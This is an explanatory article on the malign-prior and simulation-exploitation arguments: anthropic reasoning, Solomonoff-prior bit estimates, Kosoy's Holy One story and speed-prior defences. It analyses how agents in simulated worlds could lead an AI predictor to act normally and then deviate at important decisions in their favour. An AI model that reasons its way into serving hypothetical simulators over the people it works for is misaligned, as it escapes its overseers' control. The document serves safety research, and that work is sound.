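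The first calculation follows the self-indication assumption, which *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) explains as reasoning as if one had been randomly selected from all possible observers. This makes a world more probable if it has more observers in one's situation. The second follows the self-sampling assumption, under which one reasons as if selected only from observers who actually exist. According to a review of Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the selection is from one's "reference class", the group of observers that one counts oneself among.

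The figure of 0.001 depends on a reference class of only agents in the target's exact situation. Suppose the class also includes a trillion other observers in each world. About one observer in a million is then in the target's situation if the exploiter exists, and one in a trillion if it doesn't. The target's evidence is therefore about a million times more likely if the exploiter exists, and the probability of being simulated is again about 0.999. A report from the Sentience Institute calls this proportion boosting and says it isn't obvious which reference class is correct.

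Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. If the target weights worlds by copies, enough copies can outweigh any fixed doubt it has about an exploiter. Even if its prior credence in the exploiter were one in a billion, 10¹⁵ copies would make the odds that it is simulated a million to one. If the target instead uses self-sampling with the narrow class, and then learns that it is in base reality, it must cut its credence in the exploiter from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. That seems a lot to conclude about a distant civilisation from a fact about oneself.

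#### Expected numbers of simulations

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, shows that the odds of being simulated can be high even if large numbers of simulations are unlikely. Under a modest assumption, the odds are at least the expected ratio of simulated to real people, given that one is real. For example, suppose that if one is real, there is a 90% chance of no simulations and a 10% chance of 100 simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the odds of being simulated are at least ten to one.

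This doesn't settle which rule the target should use. If the target would still give the exploiter a credence of 0.001 after learning that it was itself real, the expected ratio is 1,000 and the target is almost certainly simulated. If its credence would fall to one in a billion, the expected ratio is 0.001. Thomas's result is consistent with either credence.

Thomas also argues that finding a laboratory full of simulated worlds wouldn't necessarily make it more likely that one was in a simulation. If one real world runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs another 100, which run none, then 99% of all the worlds contain no simulations, so seeing simulations would be evidence of being near the top of the hierarchy.

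A third view is that rationality doesn't require any particular credence that one is simulated. According to *Against Self-Location* (2024), an agent may reasonably be confident that it is simulated or equally confident that it isn't, because no physical process assigns it to one place or the other. If that is right, an exploiter can't rely on every rational target reaching the conclusion the exploiter wants. The exploiter would need to know how the target's designers or training led it to handle such questions.

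### Influence without a message

The exploiter sends nothing to the target and may be too far away to do so. Yudkowsky stresses that the target's own model of the exploiter does the immediate harm.

The exploiter's choice can still matter, because it is correlated with the target's model of the exploiter. A target with an accurate model will be right about whether the exploiter runs simulations, even if the two never communicate, just as two students who solve the same equation in separate rooms get the same answer. An exploiter that uses a logical decision theory therefore treats its decision to run simulations as determining what accurate targets believe, even though the decision has no causal effect on them.

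The Sentience Institute report describes a similar effect on people. Suppose they set up a fund for future simulations of people like themselves who are secretly safe from catastrophe. The fund would give them some evidence that they were already in such a simulation, although it couldn't protect them in any ordinary way.

The exploiter gains only from what the target in base reality does, and that target never sees the simulations. The exploiter would therefore prefer to convince the target that it runs simulations without running any, since it would get the same behaviour without the computation. But a target that models the exploiter accurately would foresee this and stop believing in the simulations. Pretending works only on a target whose model is too crude to tell whether the exploiter runs them.

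In comments on the Arbital article, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this kind of belief is a mistake that an AI would learn to correct. Christiano considered an AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation. It might make tens of thousands of errors, but he regarded this as a failure of learning, because the AI should learn the general lesson after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was in a simulation. If the AI was less convinced, he thought it would make only a few errors, which people could correct one by one as long as a few simultaneous errors couldn't do serious damage.

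Yudkowsky replied that the target's belief might be true. If a target is too accurate to fall for a bluff, the exploiter has a reason to run the simulations, which Yudkowsky expected to take extremely little computation. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail. A record of ordinary predictions may also be less reassuring than Christiano suggested, because simulators could behave normally until a decision that mattered to them, which is what the Oracle expected them to do.

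### What the exploiter stands to gain

An exploiter that does have to run the simulations must gain more from them than they cost. Let p be the probability that a suitable target exists in base reality, and G the value to the exploiter if the target complies. Let d be how much more likely the target is to comply if the exploiter runs the simulations than if it doesn't. If the exploiter runs N simulations at a cost of c each, they are worthwhile when

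p · d · G > N · c.

Suppose p is 0.1, d is 0.05 and compliance would give the exploiter the resources of a million star systems. The expected gain is 5,000 star systems, so a million simulations are worth running if each uses less than 1/200 of a star system's resources.

Running the simulations would probably take far fewer resources than that. Thomas cites Bostrom's estimate that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate all human thought in history using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. So if the attack isn't worthwhile, the more likely reason is that p or d is too small. If the target would believe in the simulations anyway, or would ignore them, d is zero and the exploiter has no reason to run any.

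The number of simulations needed depends on how the target counts copies. Suppose again that the target has a credence of 0.001 that the exploiter exists. If the target weights worlds by copies, the exploiter needs about 99,000 simulations to make the target 99% sure that it is simulated. If the target uses self-sampling with the narrow reference class, one simulation brings that probability to 0.0005, and no number of simulations can raise it above 0.001. An exploiter that could predict which rule its targets used would focus on those that weight worlds by copies.

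Competition could increase the number of copies an exploiter needs. Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by creating hundreds of duplicates in advance, each of which would suffer if it surrendered. The philosophers could then respond with thousands, and he with millions. Elga was uneasy that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race". Distant exploiters with opposite aims would face the same problem. If two such exploiters each run a million simulations, the target may be almost certain that it is simulated and still have no reason to favour either one.

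## The argument from priors that favour simple hypotheses

The targets discussed so far start with some credence that an exploiter exists, such as one in a thousand. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior, a well-known way of setting such credences, favours exploiters. This prior is a mathematical ideal for learning from data, and it gives simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones. Christiano argued that some very simple hypotheses describe whole worlds with agents in them, and that these agents could work out who uses the prior and try to control its predictions. The prior is malign if they control a large part of those predictions.

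### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Everything an agent observes takes the form of a string of bits (0s and 1s), and each hypothesis is a computer program that prints such a string. A program L bits long has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

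M(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum runs over those programs p, and L(p) is the length of p in bits. If a program still prints x after losing some bits from its end, the sum counts only the shorter version.

Suppose a toy computer accepts only four programs.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0000… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0101… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 1111… |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0011… |

Two of the outputs begin with 00, so the prior probability of 00 is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Only one begins with 01, so the prior probability of 01 is 1/4. An agent that has seen a single 0 should expect another 0 with probability (5/8)/(5/8 + 1/4) = 5/7, or about 71%.

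The real prior uses a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, so the sum has infinitely many terms and no computer can calculate it exactly. A program's weight doesn't depend on its running time, so a short program that runs for longer than the age of the universe gets more weight than one with slightly more code that finishes in a second.

The prior has many versions because the same program can be short on one universal computer and long on another. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so for any two of them, the difference in program length never exceeds a fixed number of bits. But as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, that number can be arbitrarily large, so two versions can give very different probabilities to the same string.

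People often present the prior as a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that the prior works because it favours simplicity. Its predictions are reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer could carry out, including hypotheses about worlds full of agents.

### Worlds inside short programs

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu imagines using the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that does this simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and outputs what that person types. The second may be shorter, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, although the program must also specify where in the universe the person is. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants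 simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in that simulation. If that other universe has simpler laws, the third program could be the shortest.

Xu compares this to a made-up programming language that works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs any text in quotation marks as a program. A program with 100 letters would take 1,000 letters to write directly in the new language. With exec it takes about 144 characters, of which 40 spell the command, 4 are brackets and quotation marks, and 100 are the original program. So the shortest program for nearly every task is ordinary Python inside an exec command. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. In the same way, the shortest program for predicting the typist may simulate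 another world, and the agents there may have reasons to change the prediction.

A short program may be enough to produce a world with agents. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and this one rule produces very complicated behaviour. Xu thinks that agents with preferences would probably evolve in many worlds with simple laws, and would come to control more and more of those worlds.

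The program must also specify an output channel, which is the part of the simulated world that determines the bits it prints. For example, one program simulates our universe and, starting in 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving iron, people could decide what that program prints, and so slightly change the predictions of anyone, in any universe, who used the Solomonoff prior. This program has very little weight because its output channel takes so many bits to describe. Agents who wanted influence would look for channels with short descriptions and use as many as they could control using few resources.

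To do any of this, the agents first have to realise that the prior includes them. In comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critical reply to his 2016 post, Christiano described how they might. In his scenario, a very old civilisation discovers that its physics matches a tiny Turing machine, a simple kind of abstract computer. It has simulated a vast number of other civilisations and knows that some, perhaps one in a million, would define a Solomonoff prior using Turing machines. The civilisation sees nothing deep or natural about such machines, so it takes the match as a clue that it may exist only as a hypothesis in somebody's prior.

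The civilisation then uses a tiny part of its resources to find out who might use such a prior and what decisions they would face. For each of these users, it works out what data they will have seen and reproduces that data exactly, because a program that gets any past observation wrong drops out of the calculation. It writes the data to every output channel it can, for instance by running extremely high-energy experiments or building enormous structures. When the user reaches an important decision, the civilisation writes whatever prediction would lead to the decision it wants, though it never finds out whether any of this worked.

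### Rough estimates

Xu tried to estimate how many bytes a program needs to describe a world with agents. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in as few as 6 bytes. Xu added 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 grid and 2 for the output channel, for a total of 16, and suggested a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

Only the first of these figures comes from real programs. The size of the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has shown that an 8-by-8 pattern can lead to intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever, and that in a variant of the game a pattern of 12 cells can copy itself.

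Xu also guesses that an agent facing an important decision would already have given the prior at least a million bytes of data. The data would have to show that someone was using the Solomonoff prior, on a particular universal computer, for a decision that mattered. If every program that fitted the data were a million bytes long, describing a world with agents would take at most 0.1% of that length. The rest could be used to pick out a world whose agents cared about this decision.

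However, if a million bytes of data come from a world with simple laws, an honest program could consist of those laws and the data's location in that world, and might be far shorter than a million bytes. A malign program has to compete with the shortest honest one, however much data there is.

The last estimate concerns how much agents gain by choosing whom to influence. Suppose a million different strings of data are equally likely to be the user's. A program that prints one of them at random has a one in a million chance of matching. Agents that care about only one of those users can make their program print that user's data every time. This makes it a million times better at predicting that user, though the agents lose all influence over the others.

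Agents would concentrate on users whose version of the prior gives the agents' own world a short description. Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, so the agents' predictions there gain a factor of a million to a billion. If the agents also ignore all but the most important one in a thousand decisions, they gain another factor of 1,000. Both figures are guesses, though Xu acknowledges that the first is uncertain and calls the second conservative.

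A reviewer of the post objected that it never compares the number of short programs that produce worlds with interested agents to the number of users of the prior whom those agents could try to influence. If there are far more users than the agents can influence, most users may be at little risk.

### Comparing a real world with a simulated one

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's more direct comparison of two universes. In Predictoria, someone uses the Solomonoff prior to make predictions. In Adversaria, a civilisation has spread through its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Dai assumes that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws, and that only their starting conditions differ.

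The table shows what a program must describe to produce the predictor's observations. K(A) is the length of the shortest program that describes A, and K(A | B) is the length of the shortest such program when B is already available.

| Part of the program | Real Predictoria | Simulated Predictoria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | K(laws) | K(laws) |
| Starting conditions | K(Predictoria's start \| laws) | K(Adversaria's start \| laws) |
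| Location | K(place of the real planet \| the above) | K(place of one simulation \| the above) |

The first row is the same for both programs. The second should be similar, since each universe starts in a state that leads to a civilisation. Adversaria's computers and its plans for using them add nothing to the program's length, because they develop from the starting conditions under the laws. In the third row, each program must pick out one place in a universe.

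A single simulation therefore has about the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion simulations together outweigh it by about a trillion to one. Suppose each universe has 10²⁴ places where the predictor could be, so that naming one takes about 80 bits. The real planet's location then has a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰, while the locations of the trillion simulations have a total weight of 10¹² × 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 2⁻⁴⁰.

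Dai notes that the comparison also depends on how often a civilisation like Predictoria's becomes like Adversaria's. If only one in a million does, the simulations outweigh the real planet by a million to one. That is an advantage of about 20 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so 10 bits means odds of about a thousand to one, and 30 bits about a billion to one. Further observations don't change these odds as long as both hypotheses predict them equally well.

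A few dozen bits is very little compared with the length of most programs. An 80-character line of text takes 640 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. So whether the argument succeeds can depend on small differences in length between descriptions that nobody knows how to write out.

#### How many mistakes the agents can cause

The same arithmetic limits how often agents can mislead a predictor. Each time the predictor gives the actual outcome a probability of one in a thousand, the true hypothesis becomes about 1,000 times more likely relative to the malign ones. If the malign hypotheses start 20 bits ahead, two such mistakes make the true hypothesis about as likely as the malign ones.

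Sterkenburg gives a general form of this limit. An error is measured in bits, as the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability the predictor gave the actual outcome. A probability of one in a thousand is an error of about 10 bits. Over any amount of data, the prior's total error exceeds that of any given program by at most that program's length in bits. If the true program is 1,600 bits long and makes no errors, the prior can make at most about 160 errors of 10 bits each.

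A second reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concluded that enough data would remove the problem, except where the predictions affect the world, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. Christiano replied that malign agents could wait for important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback. The Oracle's advice about the war is close to such a case. But Christiano also agreed that the prior's malignness is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

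### Does turning malign make a program longer?

One objection is that an honest program should always outweigh a malign one. A program that predicts correctly for a while and then lies seems to need everything in the honest program, plus an instruction that specifies when to start lying and what to predict instead. If that instruction takes 50 bits, the honest program has 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the malign one.

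This objection would be right if somebody had written the lie into the program, but in Christiano's argument the program contains only the laws of a world, its starting conditions and an output channel. The decision of agents in that world to predict well and then deviate follows from those laws and starting conditions. It needs no extra instruction, just as a short program that prints the digits of pi needs none to make a particular digit a 7. Xu gives essentially this reply.

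Even on this reply, the deviation carries a small penalty. If the agents try to influence the prior in only 1% of the worlds like theirs, their share of the weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Christiano uses this figure to argue that trying to influence the prior could take very few resources on average. A civilisation could decide at random, with a probability of 1%, to devote itself to influencing the prior and otherwise ignore it, and it would lose only about 7 bits of influence compared with a civilisation that always tried.

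Agents must also divide their weight among the occasions when they might lie. Wyeth points out that a complete hypothesis about simulated Predictoria must say when Adversaria intervenes. Suppose the predictor is certain that it is in a simulation, and that the simulators intervene once in each simulation, at a decision chosen evenly from 1,000. At the first of these decisions, the predictor gives an intervention only a 0.1% chance. The simulators have more effect if they choose among only the few decisions that matter most to them, but they then leave the predictor's other decisions alone.

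If Predictoria is real, its decisions keep passing without an intervention, and it gradually learns that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth thinks it could learn so slowly that fear of Adversaria would influence it for many years. Dai adds that simulators could end each simulation soon after intervening and use the computer to run a new one starting from Predictoria's latest history. There would then always be simulations that had behaved normally so far.

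#### An attempt to count the bits

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that such small costs add up to a large one. Agents inside a program can't see what it prints, so they have no way to check whether they have found the right output channel. The reply gives rough estimates for each thing that has to happen:

| Requirement | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 |
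| The program hasn't yet printed anything | 18 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to copy data that matters to users of the prior | 15 |
| They decide to deviate at some point | 5 |

These add up to 96 bits. The rival is an honest program that searches possible worlds for data that matters to somebody's decision, then copies that data without deviating. The reply's estimate for this program is 30 bits. On these figures, the honest program needs 66 fewer bits and so has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight.

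The estimates are very uncertain, however. The reply gives a range for each, and the low ends for the malign program add up to 47 bits, while the honest program's range extends to 100. So the same estimates allow either program to be strongly favoured.

Christiano objected that the comparison was uneven, because the honest program could search through worlds for what it needed while the malign program had to start from one particular world. A malign program could also search for something, such as a pattern that agents had built as a signal. He thought such a pattern would be easier to describe than "data that matters to somebody's decision". He also questioned the last two estimates, which together imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try to influence the prior. He found that surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

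### Why the target finds the simulation simpler

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, used a story in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* to explain how a seemingly more complicated account, with another universe and a civilisation of simulators, could count as simpler than the truth.

You wake up with no memories in a circle of chalk, surrounded by seven people in robes. They call you the Holy One and say they are wizards who spent thirty years on the spell that summoned you. Creatures from an abyss are about to break into their world, and only a mind like yours can stop them. You find that you strongly want to help whoever summoned you. You study the world, discover its laws, and see that the repair will be easy.

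But you wonder why you are the Holy One, and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid in some village, or a random clump of water in the sea. The laws that explain how this world works don't explain why you see it from this position. You study what kinds of simple universes could exist and what their inhabitants would want. You find that many would contain civilisations inclined to simulate a world like this one, and that they would simulate it from the Holy One's point of view, because the Holy One's decisions matter most. Being in such a simulation would explain why you are the Holy One. You conclude that the simulators are the ones who really summoned you, and you set out to do what they want.

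The Holy One in this story is a Cartesian agent, meaning that its hypotheses predict its observations directly and don't treat the agent as part of the world. A familiar example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines the Solomonoff prior with a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies how AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about.

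A Cartesian agent's hypothesis must include both a description of the world and a bridge rule, which specifies how the agent's stream of observations arises from that world. The bridge rule takes bits to write down, and a simulation can make it shorter.

Suppose the Holy One's world has 2¹⁰⁰ places from which a stream of data could come, including every clump of water. The true hypothesis then needs 100 bits to pick out the Holy One. The simulators care only about minds that make important decisions. If there are 2²⁰ of those, the simulation hypothesis needs 20 bits to pick out the Holy One. It also has to describe the simulators' universe and its output channel. If that takes 60 bits, and the rest of each hypothesis is the same length, the simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, and the Holy One considers it about a million times more likely than the true hypothesis.

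The result depends on which agent is reasoning. A milkmaid in the same world would find the simulation hypothesis much less convincing, because simulators would have little reason to simulate the world from her point of view. The farmer in Matolcsi's story makes the same objection to the Oracle. Two Cartesian agents can therefore agree on all the laws of the world they share and still disagree about whether it is a simulation.

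Kosoy concludes that an agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian, and is capable enough to work out what simulators would want, whether or not it uses the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy thinks neural networks could be vulnerable too, because any powerful agent needs some preference for simple explanations. Matolcsi likewise argues that the Solomonoff prior isn't essential, and the Oracle reaches its conclusion without one. But the bit counts don't apply to a neural network, because program length doesn't measure how simple a hypothesis is for a network.

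Kosoy thinks a robust defence probably has to stop agents from being Cartesian. Christiano agreed that this would remove one of the simulators' advantages, but said they would keep the one they get by concentrating on the predictions they most want to influence.

#### A sceptic's partial change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument on the grounds that the Solomonoff prior is a correct standard for reasoning. On this view, if the prior gives serious weight to being in a simulation, people should too, and no attack is taking place. Wyeth partly changed this view in April 2025, after talking with Kosoy and others, particularly Sam Eisenstat, at a conference.

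The argument is that the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for the fact that it runs on a computer. People know that anything that makes predictions about their universe must be part of it, so they aren't surprised that their observations come from a brain and not from the inside of a star. The Solomonoff prior treats a star's interior as another possible source of data, so it gives a low probability to data from inside a robot. The hypothesis that simulators produce the data would explain why it comes from a robot. Because that low probability is a mistake, exploiters could gain influence that correct reasoning wouldn't have given them.

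Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. It seems unlikely that you would be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a special interest in you. If so, you should do what it wants. Most people wouldn't accept this reasoning, but a Cartesian agent would take it more seriously.

On this view, the outcome depends largely on whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to describe than the location of one particular predictor in Predictoria. Intelligent life also has to evolve in Adversaria without being described in the program, because a program that contained a description of intelligence could use that description to find the real predictor directly. Life probably has to evolve fairly early too, since a very late moment in a universe's history may take many bits to specify. And Adversaria's civilisation has to care a great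 deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake.

Wyeth's conclusion is that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the Solomonoff prior probably isn't malign in practice.

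## Can the exploiter predict and simulate well enough?

An exploiter that meets its target doesn't need perfect predictions. In the number game with ten numbers, a first player that guesses correctly with probability r averages r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 a round. Random guessing gives −0.8, so any r above 10% does better. Agents that try to influence the Solomonoff prior have much less room for error, because one wrong bit in the data they reproduce removes their program from the calculation.

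### When each side predicts the other

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. Suppose A predicts that B will play tails, and so plays tails too. If B can predict this, B plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. The same thing happens whenever a prediction leads either player to choose one side with certainty.

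If each win is worth a dollar, the players can escape this circle by each playing heads at random half the time, and each correctly predicts the other's probabilities. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed that this escape can fail when neither player knows how much the other values winning, as in its example where the prizes are snacks and drinks instead of money.

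Suppose B gains 2 by playing tails against A's heads, gains 1 by playing heads against A's tails, and loses 1 if the coins match. If B thinks A will play heads with probability p, B expects to earn (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from tails. These are equal only when p is 0.4. If B's forecast is 0.41, B plays tails every time.

B's forecast depends on the rounds played so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so B has at most that many possible forecasts. If B's payoffs could be any real numbers within some range, the chance that one of those forecasts makes B exactly indifferent is zero. B therefore won't randomise, and neither will A, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

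Foster and Young proved that the problem remains when players plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and learning methods. In repeated games of this kind, with a small enough uncertainty about payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other. That player may occasionally forecast well, but their average error doesn't shrink to zero.

The theorem covers only players who learn from each other's moves, so it doesn't apply to an exploiter that can read the target's code or run a copy of it. It also assumes that both players always choose the better option, however small the difference. A buyer who always accepts the third offer ignores the seller's predictions, and so never makes them wrong.

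#### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if their priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives positive probability to the strategy the other is using. Priors that meet this condition are hard to find.

Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Each assumes the other plays heads with some fixed probability, and at first considers every value equally likely. After seeing the other play heads in six of ten rounds, each expects heads next with probability 7/12, or about 58%. A is therefore certain to play heads, and B is certain to play tails. Both forecasts are far off because neither player is using a fixed probability. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the best responses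 to those beliefs.

One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device unrelated to the Oracle in Matolcsi's story. A program can use it to check whether another program, which may use the same device, will output a 1 with a probability above some threshold. The device answers correctly unless the probability exactly equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

For example, suppose a program queries the device about whether the program's own probability of playing heads is above one half, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the device always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. The only consistent outcome is that the device says yes half the time and the program plays heads with probability exactly one half.

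*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a large class of agents that can reason about each other, and described the result as "purely theoretical". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it. Its class contains every strategy that a computer can carry out, and best responses to beliefs about the class. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Even players who start out not knowing the game, or that other players exist, can end up close to one if they regularly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act on it for a while.

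This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because payoffs in this setting can't be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines the predictions for programs that never finish running, and Wyeth and colleagues argue that this lets it make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

But all the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify outside special cases such as players who share a culture. A computer can imitate some reflective oracles by giving answers that eventually stop changing, but it can't tell when they have stopped. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) adds that ordinary randomising can't replace the oracle, because it doesn't make it possible to predict every opponent's next move exactly.

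Even when mutual prediction works, it doesn't help an exploiter much. In Wyeth and colleagues' version of matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up playing heads about half the time, and neither has an advantage. To exploit an opponent in such a game, a player needs to predict the opponent better than the opponent predicts it.

Similarity between agents may not provide that advantage either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can use its knowledge of itself to predict similar agents, such as those built from the same base model. But a target that reasons the same way can use the similarity too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical copies, each of these agents expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate.

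When the exploiter and the target have no contact, they can't avoid some mutual prediction, because the target has to think about the exploiter. But prediction may be easier here than in matching pennies, because a target that has decided to do what its simulators want gains nothing by surprising them. The exploiter has more trouble with a target that tries to be unpredictable.

### Influencing a prior that no program can compute

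No program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, and the agents in the malign prior argument live inside programs. They therefore can't use the prior themselves or fully simulate anyone who does. Critics object that these agents can simulate only people who use a computable substitute.

People designing a practical substitute for the ideal prior would want answers quickly, so they would probably give little weight to programs that first simulate a whole universe. If so, the agents can work out what the substitute's users will do but have little influence over them, and they can't work out how to use the influence they have over the ideal prior.

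A related objection concerns worlds that simulate themselves. If a user's predictor resembles the Solomonoff prior, it runs a huge number of programs, including the agents' program, W. The agents' simulation of this user therefore contains a copy of W, which contains its own simulation of the user, and so on.

Each copy runs more slowly than the one above it. Suppose W spends a thousandth of its running time on the copy. When a billion years have passed in W, the copy has reached year one million. The agents in W can now see what message the copy left for the user in that year, but they left the same message in their own year one million and can no longer change it.

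#### Prediction without a full copy

One reply is that an agent can influence a process without reproducing it. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice. An expert who wants to sway the decision can guess how the officials judge whom to trust and where the other nine experts are weak, without building copies of any of them. The other experts can do the same, but one who does it better still has an advantage.

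The agents could also stop simulating a user's world at the moment when the user first consults the prior. By then they know what data the user has, and they can write out that data followed by the answer they prefer. If the user has consulted the prior before, the agents have to guess the earlier answers. Guessing 20 bits correctly reduces their weight by a factor of about a million. But an honest program can't compute those answers either, so its weight falls by the same factor.

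Some problems that seem to require endless simulation also have good approximate solutions. A chess program must predict its opponent's moves, which depend on what the opponent expects the program to do. Some programs play well even though they treat moves far ahead as random.

A more formal reply uses reflective oracles. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a version of Solomonoff's method in which every program can consult one. Hypotheses can then use the predictor's own forecasts, so they can describe worlds whose inhabitants consult the predictor. This removes the mismatch between the agents and the prior they want to influence, but it doesn't show that they could steer the predictions.

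Steering could be difficult because the oracle's answers must be consistent with what the agents do after hearing them. If the agents always do the opposite of what it predicts, the only consistent forecast may be random noise. If they always do what it predicts, many forecasts are consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which one they get. One reply is that the oracle may still rule out almost every possible message. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages and only two are consistent, the agents have 99 of the 100 bits they need.

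#### Can small errors change the result?

These replies treat the agents' approximations as nearly exact, but leaving out a small effect can change a result completely. For example, air has very little friction, but a theory that ignores it implies that a wing moving steadily through the air meets no drag. This is wrong because friction matters a great deal in the thin layer of air next to the wing.

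When the agents model a user who models them, each model contains a rougher one, and the error might grow or shrink at each level. If it starts at 1% and doubles each time, it reaches 64% after six doublings. If it halves each time, the errors add up to less than 2%. Chess programs work because mistakes about distant moves usually matter less than mistakes about the next one. Nobody has shown that mistakes at deeper levels matter less in the agents' models.

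The objection therefore means that agents inside ordinary programs can't calculate the prior exactly, though they could still make useful guesses about its users. It also means that a result about the ideal prior may not hold for a practical predictor. Matolcsi's Oracle largely avoids the problem because it is an ordinary program that reasons about simulators in general terms, so a civilisation could simulate it without also having to simulate itself.

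### The cost of simulation

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers the objection that influencing other worlds would take too much computing power, which a civilisation could otherwise use for things it values. Xu replies that much of the computation need only be done once, because a civilisation that has worked out how users of the prior tend to behave can apply this knowledge to many of them. Civilisations with abundant computing power may also need only a small share of it to simulate simpler worlds.

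The agents must also be able to control what their program outputs, and they may be unable to influence the simplest output channels. In the Game of Life, for example, one simple rule is to read a single cell at the first step, before any agents exist to change it. Other channels may change too quickly for any machine to control.

Christiano replies that honest programs face similar difficulties. A program that predicts what a person will type must also skip everything that happened before the person sat down. Specifying a late start need not take many extra bits, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. If the channel is fast, the agents could work out the message first and broadcast it later, unless the physics of their world makes that impossible.

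#### Penalising slow programs

A speed prior, unlike the Solomonoff prior, gives less weight to slow programs. In a simple version, a program that is L bits long and takes t steps has a weight of

2⁻ᴸ / t,

so the penalty for running time is log₂ t bits.

Suppose that simulating the agents' world until they send a message takes 10⁶⁰ steps, while an honest program takes 10¹⁵ steps to make the same predictions. The penalties are about 199 and 50 bits. Even if the agents' program were 20 bits shorter, its length plus penalty would still be about 129 bits greater.

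An honest program that simulates our whole universe would also be very slow. A speed prior therefore favours programs that predict well by using shortcuts, and those programs may not describe the world at all. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter proposes considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. This method is computable and has an error bound like that of the Solomonoff prior. Another commenter objects that it would probably rule out our own universe as a hypothesis and might instead find a clever predictor with aims of its own. That predictor could make its few errors when they matter.

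Xu describes a related argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Suppose the quickest way to sort a set of images is to search for a neural network and then run it. A one-hour search finds a network that sorts them in two hours, and a ten-hour search finds one that sorts them in ten minutes. The shorter search is faster overall, at three hours instead of just over ten. A method that is fast overall can therefore include a part that wastes time, and a malign process could use the wasted time for its own purposes.

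Kosoy's argument about Cartesian agents also applies to speed priors. A speed penalty makes it hard for the predictor to run the simulators' world internally, but it doesn't stop a capable predictor from reasoning about likely simulators.

#### Making the prior hard to predict

A user could also make it harder for agents to know which version of the prior to target. Xu suggests letting precise historical data determine which universal computer the prior uses. An exploiter that couldn't reproduce that history wouldn't know whether the user's version gave the exploiter's world a short description.

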